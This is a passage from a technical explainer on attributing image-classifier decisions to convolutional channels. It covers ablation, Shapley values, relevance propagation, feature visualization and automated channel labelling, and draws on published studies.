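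In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues extended the test to groups of channels. They ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 by how much each mattered for telling one kind of scene from all the others. Random guessing is right half the time on this task. The top four channels for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

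| Channels set to zero | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| Top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The channels were ranked on training images and accuracy was measured on separate validation images, so the effect isn't an artefact of choosing channels to fit the test images. The pattern also held across all 365 scenes: removing each scene's top 20 channels lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. *NeurFlow* (2025) reports a similar contrast in GoogLeNet. Masking groups of core neurons from the classifier down to inception5a reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while masking random neurons had little effect.

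Removing a unit shows only what happens to a network that trained with that unit in place, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with an added reward or penalty for selectivity. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. When they reduced it almost to zero, the network lost about 2 points of accuracy. In a ResNet-18 on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

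A network can therefore classify well without class-selective channels. But attribution explains the network that training produced, and Zhou, Bau and their colleagues found that in ordinary networks some channels matter a great deal to particular classes.

### When channels interact

Leavitt and Morcos also warn that removing a single unit can mislead when several units carry the same information. GoogLeNet's several floppy-ear detectors are a likely example. If one is removed, another may be enough to support "Labrador retriever".

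Removing one detector at a time can misstate how much each contributes. Suppose two detectors have activations a and b, both equal to 1, and removing a detector sets its activation to 0. If the score is max(a, b), either detector is enough, so removing one leaves the score unchanged and each appears to contribute nothing. If the score is min(a, b), both are needed, as when a dog-head detector fires only if it receives both an ear and a snout. Removing either one then lowers the score to 0, so each appears to contribute the entire score.

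| | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing a alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing b alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the single losses | 0 | 2 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |

Removing channels one at a time measures no contribution from the redundant detectors and double the true combined contribution of the cooperating detectors. Both errors can be detected by comparing the loss from removing two channels together with the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Testing every pair in inception4d would take 139,128 reruns, but testing only pairs among the 20 highest-scoring channels would take 190.

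A network's redundancy depends partly on its training. Dropout switches off random units during training, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network can withstand dropout by copying information into several units, with only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with half the channels of its last convolutional layer switched off in each training batch. Removing any one of those channels afterwards did much less damage to the worst-hit class than in a network trained without dropout in that layer. In such a network, the scores from removing single channels could all be close to zero, even though the channels together determine the answer.

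### The smallest set that preserves the score

Instead of scoring channels one by one, a mask selects a set of them to keep. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, the mask multiplies each channel's whole activation map by a single value. For a chosen number of channels a, the method looks for the mask

m_a = argmax_m [F(m ⊗ A) − λ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²].

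The first term is the class logit computed from the masked layer. The second penalises masks that do not keep exactly *a* channels, by sorting the mask values from lowest to highest and comparing them with r_a, a list of zeros followed by *a* ones. If λ is large enough, the mask values end up close to 0 or 1. The method repeats the search for different values of *a* and reports the smallest one for which the logit is at least as high as with every channel active.

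Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi applied this to GoogLeNet's inception4d layer. They ran 300 optimisation steps for each mask, raising λ from 0 to 1,500 over the first 150. They tried 21 mask sizes, including 1, 5, 10, 20, 25 and 35 channels, so a full search takes 6,300 forward and backward passes per photograph. In their main example, 25 of the 528 channels were enough to match the original logit. Since they tried no size between 20 and 25, a slightly smaller set might also have worked.

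The other 503 channels may still have contributed to the original logit. Removing them also removes evidence against the class, which makes that logit easier to reach. In the worked example with four channels, the contributions were 3 for ear, 4 for snout, −4 for whisker and 0 for fur, a total of 3. If the contributions add exactly, snout alone gives 4, which is enough to preserve the score. The mask would therefore omit whisker, the main evidence against the class, and ear, even though removing ear from the intact layer would lower the logit by 3.

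A sufficient set therefore does not show which channels the intact network needed or how much each one contributed. For example, one detector is sufficient for max(a, b) though neither is necessary, while min(a, b) needs both. The same paper also describes a deletion search, which looks for the channels whose removal lowers the score most. This search would have to remove both detectors to bring max(a, b) to zero, but only one for min(a, b).

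Masks also give the later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. No photograph is likely to turn off 503 particular channels while leaving the other 25 at full strength. Because the optimiser searches for combinations that produce a high logit, it may find some that do so for reasons unrelated to how the network processed the original photograph.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi looked for channels that matter for a whole class by averaging the masks of all the ImageNet validation images in that class. Since mask values are nearly all 0 or 1, a channel's average is roughly the fraction of images whose mask includes it. They took the channel with the highest average for each class and judged by eye that the examples they visualised were highly specific to the class. Redundancy can distort these averages too. If two equivalent ear detectors each appear in half the masks, both average 0.5,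 and a less important channel with no substitute could rank above them.

A successor, *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026), replaces the optimiser with delta debugging, which programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to the few parts that cause the crash. The procedure starts with all the channels and splits them into two groups. If the network still predicts the same class with one group set to zero, it discards that group and restarts on the rest. If it can't discard either group, it tries smaller groups, down to single channels. It stops when removing any one of the remaining channels would change the prediction.

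The result is a minimal set but not always the smallest one, and a photograph can have several minimal sets. When channels interact, the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of channels, which is about 279,000 tests for 528 channels. The number is far lower when large groups are removed early. Khadka and colleagues preserve the predicted class but not its logit, so its margin over the other classes may be much smaller than before.

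When a network ends in an average and one linear layer, a search for a minimal set of channels that preserves the prediction may test each channel only once, on the grounds that channels there do not interact. But a single pass doesn't guarantee a minimal set. Suppose three channels add 3, 2 and −4 to the lead of "dog" over "cat", for a total of 1. Removing the 3 or the 2 would reverse the prediction, so a pass that tests them first keeps both and then removes the −4. The lead is now 5, and either remaining channel could be removed without changing the prediction. A second pass would remove one of them.

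Khadka and colleagues turned the selected channels into heatmaps and compared them with seven class activation methods, using eight networks and 2,000 ImageNet images. Their maps did better in 15 of 18 faithfulness comparisons. On 1,000 chest X-rays marked by radiologists, their maps overlapped with the marked regions 45 per cent more than those of the best competing method. These tests evaluate the maps, so they support the selection of channels only indirectly.

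### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each channel a share of the credit based on every possible combination of channels. The calculation starts with all channels removed and restores them one at a time in random order. A channel's Shapley value is the average change in the target when that channel is restored, taken over all possible orders.

With max(a, b), the detector that returns first gets 1 and the other gets 0, and with min(a, b) the reverse is true. Each detector returns first in half the orders, so in both cases each gets 1/2 on average and the total is 1, as it should be.

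For n channels, let N be the set of all of them and V(S) the target when only the channels in S are active. The Shapley value of channel i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S that leave out channel i. The formula averages the channel's effect over all sets of each size, then over all sizes. It is the only rule with these four properties:

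- A channel that never changes the target, whatever else is active, gets zero.
- Two channels that have the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- If the target is the sum of two other targets, a channel's scores for those two add up to its score for the whole.
- The scores add up to V(N) − V(∅), the difference between having all channels active and none, which is completeness.

The Shapley value is 1/2 in both examples, so it doesn't distinguish detectors that can replace each other from detectors that need each other. Removing a single detector does, since it causes a drop of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The two measures are therefore more informative together.

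### Neuron Shapley

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every subset of channels, which is impossible for the 17,216 filters that Ghorbani and Zou scored in Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. Their method, Neuron Shapley, uses three approximations to make the calculation feasible.

The first, permutation sampling, removes the filters one by one in a random order and records how much performance drops at each step. The average drop in performance when a filter is removed, taken over many random orders, is an unbiased estimate of that filter's Shapley value.

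Truncation then shortens each run. Removing about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to ruin its accuracy, so the method stops once accuracy drops below a threshold and gives the remaining filters a contribution of zero for that order. The threshold is 20 per cent in one part of the paper and 10 per cent in another. Truncation makes the calculation roughly ten times faster, but doesn't assign the last 10 or 20 percentage points of accuracy to any filter.

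The third approximation treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score. To find the top 100 filters, it takes further samples only for those whose interval contains the current 100th-highest score, because the others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, SqueezeNet, this took 8.7 per cent of the samples that plain permutation sampling needed, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

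Ghorbani and Zou measured how much each filter contributed to accuracy over many images. Removing the top 10 filters cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The most important filters were more common in early layers and detected general properties such as colour and texture. The network needs these filters, but they do little to explain why it classifies a photograph as a Labrador rather than a cat.

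For single classes, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20% of filters that mattered most to overall accuracy and scored the rest by their contribution to the share of the class's images that the network recognised. Removing the top 40 filters for "zebra", one of which detected diagonal stripes, sharply reduced recognition of zebras without affecting overall accuracy. The same method works for one photograph if the filters are scored by their contribution to a logit instead. Without truncation, testing the channels of inception4d in 100 random orders would take 52,800 partial reruns of the network.

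Ghorbani and Zou also used the scores to repair networks without retraining. One was a SqueezeNet trained on celebrity photographs to classify faces as male or female, which did badly on a second set balanced by gender and skin colour. They scored each filter's contribution to accuracy on half of that set, removed the filters with the most negative scores and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy for black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent and average accuracy from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly.

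The other repair dealt with adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it. Ghorbani and Zou scored each filter by its contribution to the attack's success rate minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 lowered the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 67 per cent. But the attack had been designed for the original network. An attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new one, and Ghorbani and Zou do not present the repair as a defence against that. Removing the filters also made attacks designed for other networks succeed 37 per cent less often on average.

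In both repairs, Neuron Shapley did better than conductance. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised average accuracy on the balanced faces only to 88.7 per cent. Getting the same protection against the attack meant removing 20 filters chosen by conductance, which left accuracy on unaltered images at 53.2 per cent. Neuron Shapley had an advantage in these comparisons because its scores come from removing filters and measuring the same quantities that the tests report.

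Ghorbani and Zou describe the two methods as needing similar amounts of computation. On a cluster of 100 machines, Neuron Shapley took 21 hours and conductance took 19, but they computed conductance separately for each filter. The later form of conductance, which follows the path through the hidden layer, scores all filters at once and would need only about 5,000 gradient calls for their 100 images at 50 steps each.

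## Locating a channel's evidence and finding out what it detects

Locating a channel's evidence in the photograph requires a map for that one channel, because the channel's score doesn't show where the evidence came from. The score also doesn't show what the channel detects. Finding that out requires example pictures or a label in words, and both can mislead.

### Three maps of the same channel

Three different heatmaps can represent one channel, and they are easy to confuse.

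| Map | Grid for inception4d | Meaning of a bright spot |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map, a(p,k) | 14 by 14 | the detector fired here |
| Contribution map, a(p,k)·g(p,k) | 14 by 14 | the detector's activity here raised the target |
| Pixel map through the channel | 224 by 224 | these pixels supplied the evidence that the channel passed on |

The heatmap that appears when a reader hovers in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is an activation map. In a photograph of a horse and its rider, for example, the channels that fire most strongly may respond to the rider, even when the target is the score for the horse (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022, *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*).

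In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared four channels in a late layer of VGG-16 that all respond to buttons. Their activation maps look much alike on photographs of remote controls and laptops, so someone who looked only at the maps might treat all four as one button detector. But channels 7 and 94, which respond to round buttons, count in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while channel 357, which responds to keyboard layouts, does the opposite. Channel 446 has little effect on either class but matters a great deal for "typewriter keyboard".

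Activation maps and contribution maps have only the resolution of the layer's grid. In inception4d, each cell stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and a neuron's receptive field extends well beyond that square. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph therefore shows only roughly what the detector responded to. A sharper map requires tracing the contribution back through the lower layers to the pixels.

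### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, traces an output back through a network. It starts with a target value, such as a logit, and treats it as an amount of "relevance" to divide up. It then divides each detector's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each unit added to the detector's input.

Let unit i have activation a_i and let w_ij be the weight that connects it to detector j in the next layer. Unit i adds z_ij = a_i·w_ij to the detector's input, and the total input is z_j = Σ_i z_ij. If detector j has relevance R_j, it passes back

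R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j,

and unit i's own relevance is the sum of what it receives, R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}.

Suppose an ear detector, a snout detector and a whisker detector have activations of 2, 1 and 1, and feed a dog-head detector and a cat-head detector in the next layer. The weights into the dog-head detector are 1, 2 and −1, so its total input is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The weights into the cat-head detector are 0.5, 0 and 3, so its total input is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. For the target "Labrador retriever", suppose the dog-head detector has a relevance of 6 and the cat-head detector has a relevance of −2.

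| | From dog head | From cat head | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 2/3 × 6 = 4 | 1/4 × (−2) = −0.5 | **3.5** |
| Snout | 2/3 × 6 = 4 | 0 | **4** |
| Whisker | −1/3 × 6 = −2 | 3/4 × (−2) = −1.5 | **−3.5** |
| Total | 6 | −2 | **4** |

The total is 4 in both layers. This property is called conservation in LRP, and it is the counterpart of completeness, with zero as the baseline. It is exact only if the detectors have no biases. A bias is part of z_j but doesn't come from any unit in the layer below, so its share of the relevance is missing from that layer's total.

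Repeating the step down to the input gives a pixel heatmap. It also gives every hidden neuron a score, and a channel's relevance is the sum of its neurons' scores over all positions. Achtibat and colleagues say that most earlier work treated these hidden scores as a by-product because nobody knew what the hidden neurons meant.

With the basic formula, LRP gives the same scores as gradient times activation in a ReLU network. If R_j = a_j·g_j for each detector in the upper layer, then R_j/z_j = g_j for every active detector. Unit i's score is therefore a_i Σ_j w_ij·g_j, which is its activation multiplied by its gradient. For example, the ear detector above has a gradient of 1.75 and an activation of 2, so both methods give it a score of 3.5.

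In practice, LRP's users modify the formula, because the basic scores are noisy when large positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. The ε rule adds a small number to the denominator, and the z⁺ rule shares relevance only among the units that contributed positively to the detector's input. Under the z⁺ rule, the dog-head detector gives 3 each to the ear and snout detectors and nothing to the whisker detector. The relevance scores become 2.5, 3 and −1.5, which still add up to 4, but the whisker detector now appears to have counted against the classification less than half as much. Achtibat and colleagues use different rules in different parts of the network, as is common, so their relevance scores can differ considerably from gradient times activation.

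### Passing relevance through one channel

An ordinary LRP heatmap adds together the relevance that arrives through every channel. Concept Relevance Propagation, or CRP, is Achtibat and colleagues' method for separating it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start at the chosen class and propagate relevance back to the layer of interest.
2. Keep the relevance of the chosen channel and set that of every other channel in the layer to zero.
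3. Continue propagating down to the pixels.
4. Repeat for each channel of interest.

In the formula, the second step multiplies R_j by 1 if detector j belongs to the chosen channel and by 0 otherwise. In the table above, keeping only the dog-head detector leaves the column 4, 4, −2, and keeping only the cat-head detector leaves −0.5, 0, −1.5. The columns add up to the ordinary result, just as the pixel maps for all the channels of a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap.

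A mask can also keep several channels of one layer, which adds their maps together. Masks in two different layers keep only the relevance that flows through the selected channels in both. Researchers can use this to trace a channel to the lower-layer channels that contribute to it. For a photograph classified as a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues traced a VGG-16 channel they labelled "animal on branch" to lower-layer channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

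If the rules conserve relevance as they pass it from a channel down to the pixels, the values in the channel's pixel map add up to the channel's score. The brightest area of a heatmap may not come from the channel with the highest score. In one photograph classified as a dog, the ordinary heatmap is brightest at the eye, but the fur channel, whose relevance is spread thinly over the whole body, contributes more in total than the eye channel.

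Adding up each channel's relevance within part of a photograph shows which channels mattered there. For a white stork, the top channels at the beak responded to shades of red, while those at the wing responded to fine lines and a woolly texture. In a photograph classified as "tabby cat", some relevance fell on flowers below the cat. The leading channels there responded to flowerpots (6.1 per cent of the area's relevance) and pasture (5.4 per cent).

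The backward pass can also start from the channel's activations instead of the class. The resulting pixel map shows what made the detector fire, regardless of whether this affected the classification. Comparing the two maps helps distinguish what the detector responded to from what the network used.

CRP is fast once the examples are available. On a single graphics card, Achtibat and colleagues computed maps for the most relevant channels in under a second and for all 512 channels of a layer in about ten seconds.

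### Choosing pictures of what a channel detects

To find out which feature a channel detects, a reader needs to see what else activates it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used optimised images from feature visualization to avoid spurious correlations. If every photograph that activates a channel shows both a snout and grass, a reader can't tell which of the two the channel detects. Optimisation favours adding grass to an image only if grass itself raises the activation.

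The simplest alternative is to run the network on a large set of photographs and show those that activate the channel most. This requires reducing each activation map to one number. Summing the activations favours textures that cover the photograph, while taking the largest favours small, distinct objects. For channel 126 in one layer of VGG-16, ranking by the largest activation picked out bow ties and neckties, but ranking by the sum picked out round, orange things. For channel 323 in another layer, the largest activations gave the legs of long-haired dogs and the sums gave sea scenes. Channel 126 mattered most for classes including "bow tie", which fits the largest activations, and channel 323 for classes including "scuba diver", which fits the sums, so neither ranking was reliably better.

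Cropping each photograph to the receptive field of the strongest neuron makes it easier to see what a channel detects, as does blacking out the pixels that score low on the channel's pixel map. One example photograph for a channel that detects red showed a field of flowers, but the channel had responded to some reddish pots in a corner. Achtibat and colleagues admit that eye-catching details in uncropped photographs misled them too.

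They also propose Relevance Maximization, which ranks photographs by how much the channel contributed to a class score instead of by how strongly it activated. For example, suppose the channel's activation is x₁ and a later detector computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If one photograph gives x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 6, the output is 0 and x₁ has no effect through this detector. If another gives x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 2 and x₁ contributes. The first photograph therefore ranks higher by activation but lower by relevance.

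The difference also appears in trained networks. Two first-layer channels in a classifier of bird species fire most strongly on green, but the network uses one of them mainly to detect yellow. In VGG-16, whether the ranking used sums or maxima made less difference to the photographs chosen by relevance than to those chosen by activation. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the photographs chosen by activation were also chosen by relevance.

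Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets. Strong activations show what the channel responds to, and high relevance shows which of those responses the network uses. The relevance ranking inherits any errors in the relevance scores, and a ranking by positive relevance leaves out photographs where the channel counted against the class.

### Polysemantic channels

Some channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Channel 350 in the layer features.26 of VGG-16, for example, responds to both cars and coarse patterns. Of the ten classes that activate it most on average, eight are vehicles and the other two are bananas and artichokes. But the classes for which it has the most relevance are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". The network apparently uses the channel's response to patterns more for recognizing reptile scales than for recognizing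 fruit and vegetables.

The channel was the second most relevant in its layer for a photograph of an alligator, with 5.1 per cent of the total relevance, ignoring signs. For the ambulance that activated it most strongly, it ranked 27th, with 0.8 per cent. An icon of a brightly coloured van would accurately show what activates this channel, but it would be very confusing in an explanation of the alligator classification.

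A channel can also respond to several versions of one thing without being polysemantic. An apple detector, for example, might fire for red apples, green apples and apples cut in half. Whether a channel is polysemantic therefore depends on what the observer counts as one thing, which may be why estimates of how common such channels are differ so much. Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier work that found polysemantic channels to be rare in networks trained on ImageNet. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labelling method FALCON could explain only about 20 per cent of neurons to its own standard, and that many of the others responded to several distinct things.

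A polysemantic channel's score for one photograph is still valid, because it measures the effect of the channel's activity whatever caused it, but the cause is hard to describe. The channel's pixel map for the photograph can help, since it shows whether the evidence came from the scales or from something else. Choosing examples separately for each class also helps. Channel 350's examples would show cars for "limousine" and scales for "alligator". Another option is to replace channels with units that have clearer meanings.

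### How far to trust an optimised image

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images show almost anything. They worked with GoogLeNet and added a small circuit to its last layer. Suppose the aim is to disguise a unit that detects feathers as one that detects doughnuts. The circuit has the following parts:

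- The original feather unit and doughnut unit supply the two possible signals.
- A small classifier decides whether the input is a natural photograph or an image made by feature visualization. This is easy, because the optimiser starts from noise and its images never look natural.
- Two intermediate units each carry one of the signals. The classifier switches off the doughnut signal for photographs and the feather signal for optimised images.
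- An output unit passes on whichever signal is left.

An output unit can respond to feathers in photographs while the image optimised to activate it shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues altered a network to produce this kind of mismatch across its whole last layer, and in one version the optimised images showed the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

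A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on optimised images usually producing much larger activations than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues gave one layer of ResNet-50 extra units that activate only when the activation exceeds that natural range. All 512 channels in the layer then had nearly identical optimised images, while accuracy did not change.

Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary GoogLeNet, which no one had sabotaged, and concluded that images optimised for its output classes do not explain how it processes natural images. They compared the activations that the optimised images produced in every layer with those produced by natural photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for an optimised image of a class were no more similar to those for photographs of that class than the activations for photographs of different classes are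 to each other. The similarity rose only in the last third.

That conclusion is a little too strong for channel icons. The test used units in the last layer, which represent whole classes, whereas an image optimised for a channel in the middle of the network passes through fewer layers to reach it. An image can also show the right feature and still activate the lower layers in an unusual way. But the test is still a good reason not to treat an icon as a typical example of what activates a channel.

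An optimised image shows what activates a channel most, but not how the channel responds to other inputs. Suppose two channels both reach their highest activation, 10, for the same floppy ear, but one gives 9 for a bicycle wheel and the other gives 0. Both have the same optimised image. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them does not guarantee a better prediction for a new input than guessing the midpoint of those two activations. It does not even guarantee correctly predicting whether the new activation will be nearer the highest or the lowest. Such a guarantee does exist for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

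The theorem concerns the worst case, so people could still make useful predictions from the pictures in practice. Experiments with people give mixed support for this. Geirhos and colleagues cite four studies published between 2020 and 2024 to support their view that optimised images carry some information but that people often struggle to interpret them. In one of these studies, Borowski and colleagues found that natural photographs explained a convolutional network's activations better than optimised images did. Achtibat and colleagues cite the same study as a reason for using photographs.

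Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form ideas about a channel but not to confirm them, and always showing photographs alongside the optimised images. They add that even this combination can fail, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate which photographs are chosen.

### Labels in words

Labelling channels automatically is appealing because a layer can have hundreds of them. The program usually generates candidate labels first, from a fixed vocabulary or a model that describes images, and then scores how well each candidate fits the channel.

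Labels based only on the strongest-activating photographs often name the wrong thing. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats like to sit in them. A spiderweb detector may get the label "spider". To correct this, they pair each strongly activating photograph with a similar one on which the unit's activation is below its average, such as a cat in a carton with a cat on a sofa. A model that can read images then receives both groups and must describe what is in the first but missing from the second.

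They apply the same idea to scoring. A network such as CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that a picture and a phrase that fits it get similar vectors. Let u be the vector for the activating photograph and v the vector for its counterpart, both of length 1. The method replaces u with

u − γ(u·v)v,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. Suppose that one direction stands for "carton" and another, at right angles to it, for "cat". The activating photograph is (0.6, 0.8) and its counterpart is (0, 1). Before the correction, "cat" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 0.5, the vector becomes (0.6, 0.4) and "carton" wins. Bouanani and colleagues report more accurate and more specific labels than earlier methods gave, including in a classifier of skin lesions. A poor counterpart can also remove part of the real feature, which is why they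 keep γ adjustable.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for labels by trial and error. A language model proposes a label, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the program measures how strongly they activate the channel. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose a better label. After ten rounds, it also tries a broader label that covers the best three. In one case, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the channel more strongly.

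The table compares LINE with three other methods on ResNet-50, with results averaged over 100 channels. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose from existing concepts. Describe-and-Dissect, from 2025, describes crops of the photographs that activate a channel most strongly, then summarises the descriptions.

| Method | Separates pictures of the label from others | Correlation with activations on photographs |
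|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 |

The middle column is the chance that a generated picture of the label activates the channel more strongly than a picture from a comparison set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This test suits LINE, which looks for labels whose generated pictures activate the channel. The last column is the correlation between the channel's activations on photographs and another model's estimates of how well each photograph fits the label. All four correlations are very low, which may be partly because most photographs have nothing to do with any given label. Still, the low correlations suggest that a label can name something that activates a channel and still be a poor guide to how the channel responds to ordinary photographs. Describe-and-Dissect had a higher correlation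 than LINE on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places.

Labels are useful for searching and sorting channels. When explaining a particular classification, it is safer to keep the photographs next to the label so readers can notice when the two don't match.

### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues combined these tools to explain why VGG-16 classified a photograph as "safe". An ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They added up the relevance of each channel in layer features.30 within that band and found several that stood out, including channel 361.

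The photographs that activate channel 361 most strongly show thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. The photographs for which it is most relevant mostly show written characters. The channel therefore seems to detect thin white strokes, which the network often uses to recognise lettering.

To test whether the classification depended on the watermark, Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in the four leading classes at each step. They concluded that the channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive, so the network must also have used other features of the picture.

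Another VGG-16 classified a photograph of a surfer as "swimming trunks", but the most relevant channels responded to skin, hair, the upper body and water, and none of them responded to the trunks. Setting the channels for bare skin to zero quickly reduced the network's confidence.

Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes that the network recognises using channel 361. They found whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, whose photographs had similar watermarks, many of them hard to see. A saliency map had been enough to find the watermark on the safe, but this search required knowing which channel had responded to it.

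The same search found two legitimate uses of the channel, which contributes to "puma" by detecting whiskers and to "spiderweb" by detecting the web. Channel 361 isn't really polysemantic, since everything it detects here is a thin, pale line. The later layers use its output differently depending on what other detectors find nearby. Deleting the channel would remove some of the network's reliance on watermarks but could make it worse at recognising pumas and webs. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the problem separately for each affected class.

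The test with the 20 channels covers one photograph and one layer. Other channels may have carried information about the watermark, and some of the 20 may also have responded to parts of the safe. Erasing the watermark from the photograph and running the network again would test the watermark's importance more directly.

### Do channel explanations help people?

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people notice when a network relies on something it shouldn't. They trained two versions of VGG-16. For the first, only photographs from 30 classes had a thick black border, so the network learned to use the border to classify images. For the second, every photograph had the border, so it was useless for telling classes apart. Cropping out the border lowered the class logit by an average of 31.2 per cent in the first network and 0.3 per cent in the second.

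The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five kinds of explanation. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the classification. The channel-based explanation showed the four most relevant channels in one layer, with a pixel map, example photographs and a suggested label for each. The other four kinds of explanation were ordinary heatmaps.

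| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-based (CRP) | 89.1% | 72.6% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

People who saw the channel-based explanation were right most often, 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for regions of the image, and 56.6 per cent for LRP. Guessing would be right half the time, and integrated gradients hardly improved on that, yet the people who used it were the most confident. Those who saw the channel-based explanation rated it the least clear, though only just behind Grad-CAM. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information may have overwhelmed some of them.

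The comparison with LRP is the most informative, because CRP propagates relevance the same way. The gain of 24 percentage points must come mostly from what the channel-based explanation adds, but the study doesn't show which addition was responsible. A program suggested the labels, and the researchers corrected some by hand. A label that mentioned a border or a frame would have revealed much of the answer, whatever the maps and photographs showed. A fairer comparison would have included a version without labels.

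The task was also easier than most real investigations, because the participants knew exactly which flaw to look for and the researchers had built it into the network. All the results come from one type of network and one artefact, and from members of the public who may have been working on other tasks for hours. Even with the channel-based explanation, people wrongly blamed the border in 27.4 per cent of cases where it had almost no effect.

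## When groups, directions or sparse features replace channels

Because some channels are polysemantic, researchers have looked for other units to score, such as mixtures of channels that respond to a single thing. Gradient times activation works for any mixture, but choosing different units changes the list of contributors.

### The same total along different axes

Suppose a layer has two channels and one position, with activations a = (3, 1) and gradients g = (1, −1). The channels contribute 3 and −1, for a total of 2. The activations also define a point on a plane with one axis per channel. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new directions, each an equal mixture of the channels.

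| Direction | Activation | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 1 | **3** |
| Channel 2 | 1 | −1 | **−1** |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 2.83 | 0 | **0** |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | **2** |

The total is still 2, but the new list contains no evidence against the class. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the general rule. If a matrix M converts the activations to new axes and the later layers undo the conversion, a becomes Ma and g becomes M⁻ᵀg. The product g·a stays the same, but its individual terms can change completely.

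This freedom can make a list useless. In the example, the direction that received the whole total is the direction of the gradient. Directions at right angles to the gradient have no effect on the target, so an axis along the gradient always receives the whole total. At GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer, one could choose an axis along the weights for "Labrador retriever" and correctly report that it contributed the entire logit, apart from the bias. But that report wouldn't show whether ears or snouts contributed.

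### What makes channel axes special

A ReLU acts on each channel separately, so the network's output depends on which axes the ReLU uses. Suppose two channels have the values (2, −2). The ReLU turns them into (2, 0). Measured along the diagonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the original point is (0, 2.83). A ReLU applied to those coordinates would leave them unchanged, and converting back to the original channels would give (2, −2) instead of (2, 0).

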